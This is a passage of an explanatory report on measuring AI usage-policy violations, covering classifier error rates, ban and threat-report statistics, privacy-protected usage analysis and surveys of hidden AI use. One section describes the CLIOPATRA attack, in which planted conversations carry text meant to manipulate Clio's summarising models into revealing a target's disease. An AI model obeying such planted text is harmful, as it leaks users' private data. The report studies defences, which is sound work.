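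Measuring specificity precisely takes a lot of checking. If reviewers examine 1,000 compliant conversations and find that the classifier flagged five, the best estimate of specificity is 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98.8% to 99.8%. With a 1.2% flag rate and 80% sensitivity, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.3%. A hand review of 100 random conversations, the size of Clio's, couldn't narrow that range at all. A published rate should include this uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), a test of political leanings in language models, does this by resampling the hand-labelled examples along with the model's answers, so that uncertainty about the error rates widens the final interval.

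The correction can be large on real records. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of vulnerability. The models flagged substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. Substance misuse is also fairly common compared with most violations of a usage policy.

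Correcting the flag rate doesn't work when the detector misses every violation. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge checked a batch of conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers. It flagged none of them, so the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A low flag rate is therefore good evidence of few violations only if the provider has separate evidence that the detector catches the violations in question.

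That evidence has to come from conversations sampled independently of the detector. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly sampled conversations from a mental-health chatbot without seeing the automatic labels. If a review of n random conversations finds no missed cases, the true rate of misses is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5%, which still allows for up to 5,000 missed cases per million conversations.

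Error rates also change over time. If a classifier flags 5% of résumé conversations by mistake, and a bad job market raises their share of traffic from 2% to 6%, the overall flag rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who applies last year's specificity will wrongly report that prevalence has risen by a quarter of a percentage point. A determined violator can also lower the classifier's sensitivity by learning which phrasings it misses.

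### Bans and threat reports

Providers mostly publish information other than violation rates. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices, that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That is almost eight times the total for the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
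|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans depends on how many accounts break the rules, what share of them the provider detects, and how many innocent accounts it bans by accident, so the rise in bans does not show that misuse grew eightfold. If 10,000 accounts break the rules every month and the provider improves its detection rate from 20% to 80%, bans quadruple while behaviour stays the same. Bans would also rise if the number of users did, and the hub does not include the total number of accounts needed to calculate a ban rate.

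The published grounds for a ban have changed as well. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its supported regions policy. The hub gives one total for all of these bans, so an account banned for using Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as one banned for writing ransomware. Readers can't tell from the totals whether Anthropic started banning accounts on new grounds or only changed its description of existing practice.

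Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, in some cases to companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts, and when Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it. If a provider bans these accounts faster, the operator may create more of them, which raises the count of banned accounts again.

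Appeals give a little information about false alarms but none about violators Anthropic never caught. If the only mistaken bans in early 2026 were those Anthropic overturned on appeal, 0.4% of its bans were wrong. If mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably closer to 0.4%, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than the operator of a disposable account. The jump in successful appeals suggests that the extra bans affected more innocent users, or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse bans.

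The child-safety figures show the effect of detection more directly, because Anthropic changed its tools between reports. In the first half of 2025, it searched for known abuse images using hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list. It sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In the second half, when it was also using classifiers that can recognize images not on the list, it sent 5,005.

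The classifiers probably don't account for the whole increase. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. Hash-matching, the older method, was therefore finding far more than before, although a report may contain several pieces of content and the units aren't strictly comparable. More users, more uploads, longer lists of known images and more abuse could all have contributed. The ban totals would be much more informative with a similar breakdown by detection method, which lets readers set aside the part of a rise that comes from a new tool.

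Threat reports can describe what a violation involves in far more detail than any classifier's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to rebuild its malicious software automatically whenever security products detected it. The investigation found that the targets included more than 20 organizations. However, Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel and states that they aren't typical misuse, so their number and mix can't be used to calculate a rate.

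Only one reported case of misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic cites the safeguards on those models as an explanation. Stronger safeguards may well have deterred people, but fewer users or misuse that was harder to detect would also lead to few reported cases.

OpenAI's reports have similar limits. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network might be a handful of accounts or a large operation, and the count leaves out anything OpenAI missed or chose not to report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also presents case studies, describing accounts that used ChatGPT to create content for invented personas and to automate their social media work. The company's February 2026 report adds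 that such actors may use several AI models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only a fragment, which may look harmless, and two providers may each count the same operation.

### Sampling what people see

Social media platforms have faced this problem for longer, and one answer is a prevalence metric. The platform draws a random sample of content, decides which items break its rules, and reports the violating share. The sample doesn't depend on what moderators have already caught, so it includes violations that enforcement missed.

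Such metrics can weight content by impressions, the number of times people see it, so that a forbidden post with a million views counts for much more than one with three. Simple random sampling is inefficient when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a sample of 10,000 views would contain only about ten violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* therefore uses a model to sample likely violations more often, then reduces their weight to compensate. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check some of the labels to estimate its error rates.

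Enforcement counts and prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, can move in opposite directions. When a platform removes violating posts faster, removals go up but prevalence should go down. If both rise, violations are probably growing faster than the platform can remove them. Removals rise in both cases, so a count of removals alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Random sampling doesn't make the labels right, and the platform still writes the rules, draws the sample and labels it. To check the results independently, outsiders would need to confirm that the sampling was random and relabel part of the sample. They would also need to know when the rules changed, since a narrower definition of hate speech lowers its measured prevalence even if the content stays the same.

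AI providers could publish the same kind of metric for conversations, though views would be a poor denominator because only one person sees most conversations. They could instead report the share of conversations or the share of accounts that violate policy, and the two may differ widely. Either would be easier to interpret than a count of 11.4 million bans.

### Outside researchers with their own questions

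In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data to answer their own questions. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

Anthropic picked groups it already had relationships with. Each group chose its research questions and designed its study, with technical help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers, and no outside researcher saw a raw conversation. Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from April and May 2026. The data didn't include business customers, and the Claude Code users had all agreed to let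 Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

By contract, Anthropic could review the work to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to catch information that might help people break its policies, and to check the accuracy of the research. Anthropic reports that it asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method and otherwise had no say over their conclusions. It also checked all the clusters before handing them over, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of them, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations. The Oxford figure leaves out one question because Anthropic withheld all the results for it, suspecting that poor wording had made them misleading.

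These cuts are small but not random. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a safety system, but the missing conversations are among the most important for estimating how often people break the usage policy.

None of the groups set out to measure policy violations. The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude. More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often helped people clarify what they wanted.

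The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot. Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's analysis suggested that newer models save more time on coding tasks. It relied on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR found that these estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study.

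All of these results depend on Claude's labels, which the researchers couldn't check against the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, where they could compare each label with the text. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford paper, gives the example of a WildChat request to invent a fictional world. This counts as low in consequence because the user can freely revise the result and little happens if it is bad. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

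Classification errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose Claude labels 55% of conversations as consequential, with a sensitivity and specificity of only 85% each. The corrected share is (0.55 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 57%, so the errors barely change the finding. With the same specificity, Claude would flag 15% of conversations for a violation that never occurred. The pilot's method is therefore much safer for a broad finding like Stanford's than for a rate of policy violation.

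The groups were free to ask unwelcome questions and publish the answers, which is an improvement over studies run entirely by the provider, and Anthropic has released the aggregate results for others to analyse. To estimate violations independently, outsiders would also need to label a random sample of real conversations themselves. Anthropic already lets a few of its own staff read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Extending this access to outside reviewers and to unflagged conversations would reduce privacy somewhat, and reviewers would need to label several thousand conversations to estimate the specificity precisely enough.

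## What privacy protection allows to be measured

Outsiders could check rates of policy violation far better if they could read the conversations, but people tell chatbots private things about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Outsiders instead get aggregate results with some form of privacy protection. The form of protection determines which violations can show up in those results.

Heuristic protection, as used in Anthropic's Clio, removes identifying details, drops small groups and has a model check the output. Formal protection adds a calculated amount of random noise so that the results reveal little about any one conversation or person.

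### Dropping small groups

An aggregation threshold is the minimum number of conversations or users a group must contain before the provider releases anything about it. Suppose the threshold is 50 conversations and a behaviour occurs once in every 10,000. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, would contain about 25 examples, so the provider would release nothing about them. Doubling the sample would give only about an even chance of reaching 50, because the number of examples varies from sample to sample. A 95% chance of reaching 50 would require roughly 630,000 conversations.

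A behaviour can have no published cluster of its own even if it occurs in 50 or more of 250,000 conversations (0.02%), because the system may split the examples across several clusters. If it divides 120 examples into three clusters of 40, none of them is large enough to publish. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so the examples may be in a published cluster whose description is mostly about something else. The minimums apply to accounts as well as conversations, so a cluster of 500 violations from a single account would also be too small.

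Readers can sometimes recover a dropped count by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which leaves one with high frustration. The company doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organization. Subtraction requires a question with a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't work for open-ended clusters.

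*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how much a threshold and redaction protect people by planting unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and then clustering them. When the cluster summaries quoted users, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. With a threshold of 25 conversations and automatic redaction, nothing leaked. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings and would have missed a phrase like "the only dentist in the village". The 50 out of 52 isn't an estimate of Clio's leak rate, because Clio writes general descriptions instead of quoting users.

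*CanaryBench* is more useful for showing what a threshold removes. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32 (41%), but the remaining clusters still held 1,699 of the 1,835 planted strings (93%). The threshold therefore removed many categories but little of the traffic. This works well for studying how people generally use AI but poorly for studying adherence, since violations are often in the small categories.

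### Adding noise

The standard formal guarantee is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is published. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as a conversation. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

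Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give a stricter guarantee. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in 100,000. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, any result is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the data, even if they already know all the others.

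To protect a count, a provider can add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. If one protected record can change the count by at most k, the noise needs a scale of k/ε, and its standard deviation is about √2 · k/ε. With k = 1 and ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and a true count of 25 would usually come out between 19 and 31.

Formal protection can make a rare behaviour easier to measure than a threshold of 50 does, provided the analyst decided in advance to count it. False alarms would matter much more. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier would produce about 250 of them, ten times the number of real examples.

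Finding behaviours that nobody thought to count is harder. Google's Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present as a formal alternative to Clio, works in four steps:

1. It computes an embedding for each conversation, much as Clio does.
2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
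4. A model writes a description of each cluster from its keywords alone.

The model receives no conversation text in the last step, so a user can't hide an instruction in a chat that makes the model reveal someone else's secrets. The total ε is the sum of the ε values used for choosing the centres, the sizes and the keywords. If the keyword list comes from private conversations, creating it adds to the total.

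Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics it found in common with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. Urania found 90.7% of the copy's topics without noise, 72.3% at the loosest privacy setting and 7.8% at the strictest, where the number of clusters had dropped from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict, since its components add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a result to be 148 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it.

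The first tightening of the settings removed 11% of the summaries but lowered topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation, but they couldn't tell which from their evaluation. If those are the rare types, an analyst who looks for violations in the summaries will undercount them.

Noise can also create topics that no user discussed. When an empty cluster passes the size threshold by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, which the model then turns into a description. An analyst could therefore report a type of violation that never happened.

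Two newer methods avoid some of these problems. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a hierarchy of topics from keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold, instead of using clustering. Tighter privacy makes its topics coarser, whereas it would make Urania's incoherent. If no keywords pass, the model suggests topics from its general knowledge, so a sensible list of topics isn't evidence that anybody discussed them. Readers have to judge that from the noisy size of each topic.

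*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare categories get lost when a system has to discover them. A category is reported only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. One version of this threshold is 1 + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 10 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 44. It rises when the same privacy budget has to cover more questions about the data. If the analyst splits the budget evenly across four attributes with three levels of detail each, the threshold is about 167.

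*SHIP* compensates by having a model propose categories that the data alone didn't reveal. A provider measuring adherence can often skip discovering categories because its usage policy already names the forbidden activities. It can count those directly and keep the open-ended methods for unforeseen violations.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, so it is weaker for people who have many. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. At that ε, including a person's only conversation changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 1.04. For a person with 100 conversations, ε could be as high as 4, which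 allows a factor of 55.

Protecting a person, rather than a single conversation, requires enough noise to hide all of their conversations at once. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is 2.8 if each person can contribute one record to a count and about 283 if each can contribute 100, which is too much noise to make out a true count of 25.

One way around this is to limit each person's influence. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's contributions across a fixed list of concepts and scales down any total that exceeds a cap to the cap itself. The amount of noise then depends on the cap, regardless of how many records a user has. With a cap of 5 and an ε of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

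The table shows what would usually (95% of the time) be published for a behaviour with a true count of 25.

| Protection | Published result |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 conversations | Nothing |
| ε = 0.5, one record per person | 19 to 31 |
| ε = 0.5, up to 100 records per person | −574 to 624 |
| ε = 0.5, each person's total capped at 5 | −5 to 55, if the cap affects none of the 25 |

The cap will often affect some of them. Suppose a user has 100 conversations, each about one concept, and ten of them break the policy. Scaling the user's total from 100 to 5 makes those ten violations count as half of one. If heavy users commit most violations, the published count will be far too low. The measured share of violations also becomes something between a share of conversations and a share of users, which is fine for some purposes if readers know this.

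Protecting privacy also makes it harder to validate labels. Tucker-Ray and colleagues promised that nobody would read individual prompts, so they couldn't check the labels by hand, and they describe their results as directional rather than precise. They also couldn't see whether a user came back for another conversation, and data like these don't show whether 100 violations came from 100 people or from one.

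Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but doesn't itself stop people from reading the conversations. A provider could therefore have a few reviewers label a random sample, then publish the classifier's error rates with noise added. The noise matters more when the sample is small. If reviewers find five false flags among 1,000 compliant conversations, that count has a standard deviation of about 2.2 from chance alone, and the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. Labelling more conversations would reduce the problem.

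### An attack on Clio and an audit of it

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so the case for its safety depends on tests. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed synthetic medical chats with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection. In each trial, the attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer the target's disease from the published cluster descriptions.

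The attacker could add conversations to the data. These planted conversations resembled the target's chat, so that Clio would group them with it, and contained text meant to manipulate the models that write the summaries. Clio's minimum group size was little help because planted conversations count towards it. If the minimum is 50, 49 planted conversations and the target's own are enough for Clio to publish a description.

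In the most vulnerable set-up, which used Qwen models, the attack produced an answer for 65 of 100 targets, and 98.4% of the answers were correct. With Claude models it produced an answer for only 17, all of them correct. An attacker who guessed from the known facts was right for 22% of the targets but could not tell which guesses to trust.

The attack also got harder as the amount of data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26 of the 100 targets among 1,000 chats, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. So 65% would be a poor estimate of the risk to a Claude user in a study of 250,000 conversations, though the results give no reason to think the risk is zero. Across all the models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters, and Clio's own privacy check didn't reject any of them.

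Anthropic commissioned a team at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to test its actual release. It gave the team the published clusters and a description of the threats it wanted to prevent. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. The team couldn't re-identify anyone. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the cluster's description, but not to any person or organization using the project.

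These findings are compatible because the attackers had different powers. The Imperial team could only analyse what Anthropic had published. Anthropic considered planted conversations and judged them impractical, because outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study and the conversations would have to survive random sampling, clustering and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send conversations on a huge scale. They think audits are most informative when they assume an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

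Random sampling probably protects individuals better than this exchange suggests. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, which may be feasible. But the target's conversation would still have a 99.9% chance of being left out, however many the attacker planted. An attacker who would accept any of several thousand victims has much better odds. Annamalai and colleagues are therefore right that Anthropic's audit doesn't settle the matter, even if a particular study poses little risk to a particular person.

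They also attacked a version of Urania. With ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the extracted diseases were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both values of ε are far too large to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee, but the noise still seems to help in practice.

Anthropic's main response to the audit is to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. If the new minimum were 200, for example, researchers would need a sample of two million conversations before they could expect to see a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, even if every example came from a different user.

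### Who is missing from the data

The pilot's data covers only part of Claude's use, because the pilot left out business and API customers, as well as Claude Code users who hadn't agreed to share their data. Many of the rules on human oversight and confidentiality apply to people using AI at work, so the pilot provides little evidence of whether people follow them. Leaving out business customers does protect privacy, because a cluster description could otherwise expose a company's unannounced plans.

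Other use leaves no data with the provider. Some services delete each conversation once the model has answered, and a model running on someone's own computer sends no data to the developer.

Let c be the share of conversations that the data cover, p₁ the violation rate among them and p₂ the rate among the rest. The overall rate is then

p = c · p₁ + (1 − c) · p₂.

If the data cover 60% of conversations and 0.2% of those break a rule, the overall rate depends on the other 40%. If 1% of those break the rule, the overall rate is 0.52%, more than double the measured rate. If none do, it is 0.12%. Sampling more of the covered conversations doesn't help determine which overall rate is correct.

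The direction of the bias depends on why users are missing from the data. A law firm may refuse to share data because it takes confidentiality seriously, and it may follow the usage policy just as carefully. Leaving out such firms makes the measured violation rate too high. People planning fraud have a reason to prefer a model that keeps no records, and leaving them out makes the rate too low. There is no particular reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

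Enforcement can increase the second bias. Suppose 1,000 of a million monthly conversations break the rules, and stricter enforcement pushes 400 of them onto models that people run themselves. The measured rate falls from 0.10% to 0.06%, although the total number of harmful conversations across all models is the same. A provider can't measure what happens elsewhere, but it could publish the share of its own traffic that was eligible for the sample, so that readers would know how much of that traffic they have to guess about.

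### Research, enforcement and the law

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees cannot see raw conversations in research runs of Clio, and these runs never examine a specific person or customer, but the company can trace the results of safety runs to accounts.

A research run can therefore help estimate how common a violation is but can't establish whether a given customer committed it. Safety runs can help with both, and because they keep small clusters, they contain rare behaviours that research runs drop. Outsiders are least likely to see the most useful data on violations. Anthropic could narrow this gap by publishing counts from its safety work with added noise, and these counts wouldn't identify any account.

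Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. The regulation treats statistics and scientific research as compatible purposes if suitable safeguards are in place. Its preamble describes statistical results as aggregates that aren't used to make decisions about a particular person. Counting how many conversations break a rule is therefore easier to justify than using the same conversations to punish a user or report an employee to an employer. A provider may well have a legal basis for enforcing its policy, but it needs one for that specific purpose and must tell users about it. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion or political opinions, which are common in conversations with chatbots.

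The GDPR covers the processing of personal data that produces anonymous results, but not the results themselves. Anthropic aims for anonymity and assesses its releases against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. No combination of attributes in the data may be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, and the data must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. Anthropic assumes an attacker like the "motivated intruder" described by the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will use any public resource, but with added access to the most capable AI models.

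The minimum size of a group depends partly on its subject. Anthropic points out that narrowing a cluster to twenty people is much less serious if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship. Being identified as a likely rule-breaker can also do serious harm, so violations may need larger groups than harmless topics do, even though there are usually fewer violations to group.

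## Surveys and text statistics on undisclosed AI use

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in any AI provider's data, such as those who run a model on their own computers, but they depend on people admitting what they do. This makes it especially hard to measure whether people disclose their AI use, since someone who hides it from an employer or editor may also hide it from a researcher. But AI leaves statistical traces in text, so researchers can estimate from these traces how many people used it and compare that with how many say they did.

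### What employees admit

One of the largest surveys of hidden AI use at work is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

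Employees who used AI answered a series of questions that began "At your work, how often have you…". 57% said they had used AI in non-transparent ways, such as avoiding mention of it or presenting AI-generated content as their own. About 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. These percentages count everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who had done so only once.

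The 57% doesn't measure rule-breaking, because many of these people may not have been required to disclose their AI use. Only two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it had one. A policy may also restrict what employees can upload without requiring them to disclose AI use.

Inappropriate use was most common among employees whose organization had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may be ineffective. But the figures cover only employees who use AI, so they exclude anyone who obeyed a ban by avoiding it. If a ban stopped 90 of 100 employees from using AI and the other ten ignored it, the violation rate in a survey of AI users would be 100%.

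Fear of looking incompetent is one reason to hide AI use. Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 employees of consulting and professional-service firms in Türkiye. Those who worried that disclosing AI use would make them seem less competent reported more hidden use, while those with adequate official tools reported less. Anonymous surveys should reduce this fear, but the Melbourne researchers still warn that their figures may be too low.

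People also tend to report more AI use by others than by themselves, but this gap isn't necessarily evidence of under-reporting. In the Melbourne survey, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Many colleagues can notice one careless employee, so the second figure could be higher even if everyone answered honestly. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed the average student did. Both answers could be honest, because if 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it.

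### Surveys that conceal individual answers

Randomised response lets researchers ask about rule-breaking without learning what any one person did. It dates from a 1965 paper by Warner, which *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) builds on. In a simple version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly.

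Suppose 62% of respondents say "yes". The coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 12 come from the half who answered honestly. The estimated rate of rule-breaking is therefore 12/50, or 24%. This is the same correction as for a classifier's false alarms, except that the researcher creates the false alarms on purpose and knows their rate exactly. A "yes" is weak evidence against the person who gives it, because only 24 of every 62 people who say "yes" (39%) have broken the rule.

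The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about five times as many respondents.

Some respondents also refuse to say "yes" when the coin toss requires it. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, note that the method only partly eliminates evasive answers. If a tenth of respondents always say "no", the share of "yes" answers in the example falls from 62% to 55.8%, and the estimate drops from 24% to 11.6%. Researchers can correct for this by giving two groups different chances of a forced "yes". A lower chance reduces "yes" answers only among people who follow the rules, so researchers can compare the groups to estimate how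 many people always say "no".

Another design, the crosswise model, has no obviously safe answer. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* describes how it pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one whose probability is known, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. Respondents reveal only whether their two answers are the same. Careless answering pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 5% of people break a rule and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 9.5%.

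*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 students at a large European university and used randomised response to estimate how many cheated in examinations with unauthorized AI. Indirect surveys about AI rules seem to focus on students and online workers, so there is much less evidence on how far office employees under-report their AI use.

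Online surveys often use a list experiment instead of randomised response. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains that randomised response is harder to run online and that respondents trust it less. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements and reports how many are true. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group counted the sensitive statement as true.

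| Survey | Admitted when asked directly | List-experiment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese undergraduates, cheating with AI | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| UK undergraduates, cheating with AI in the past year | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| Workers on Prolific, ever using AI to help with a study | 11.3% | 14.2% |

The Vietnamese figures come from *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, in which Nguyen and Goto conclude that students conceal cheating when asked directly. Newton (2025) used a similar method in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* His sensitive statement was that the student had cheated with AI on at least one university assessment in the past year.

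Newton's estimate of 21.9% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%. The two methods also gave students different response options. When asked directly, 9.4% of students said they had used AI but didn't know if it was cheating, an option the list didn't include. If these students had counted the list's statement as true, they and the students who admitted cheating would together make up 18.3%, which is 3.6 points below Newton's estimate. The gap between the two methods' results could therefore come largely from uncertainty about the rule, with much less concealment than it suggests.

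Students' comments support this reading. One who had used AI to turn research notes into a first draft called this cheating, while another who had asked it for an essay plan didn't. Yet 85% of the students said they knew their university's rules.

Question wording matters in very large surveys too. In an interview with Kapoor, the Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov discussed a study in *Science* of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities. An indirect method indicated that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov considers this estimate conservative because students had to recognize that their use wasn't allowed. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), by two researchers at Arizona State University, objects that the question covered only submitting AI-generated content as one's own. A biology student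 who got multiple-choice answers from a chatbot could truthfully say no. The data are also from spring 2024, so they can't show how common cheating is now.

### Survey answers and chat logs

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers with records of what people did on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. In July 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,500 workers, some with a direct question and the rest with a list experiment. The two estimates were 11.3% and 14.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

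They also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. They used a classifier to detect whether the chats had supplied answers. It flagged only 1% of submissions, but 68.4% of the workers had at least one flagged submission.

The people who shared their logs used ChatGPT more than the average worker, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 14% and 68%. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the overall figure would be 43%, three times the list-experiment estimate.

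Some workers may have forgotten using ChatGPT rather than lied about it. Those with logs had averaged nearly 1,750 submissions each, and one forgotten chat was enough to count. The classifier may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one unassisted submission in 1,000, a worker with 1,750 submissions would have an 83% chance of at least one false flag. The actual risk was smaller because the classifier only judged submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use, but the 68% figure is still far more sensitive to such errors than the 1% figure.

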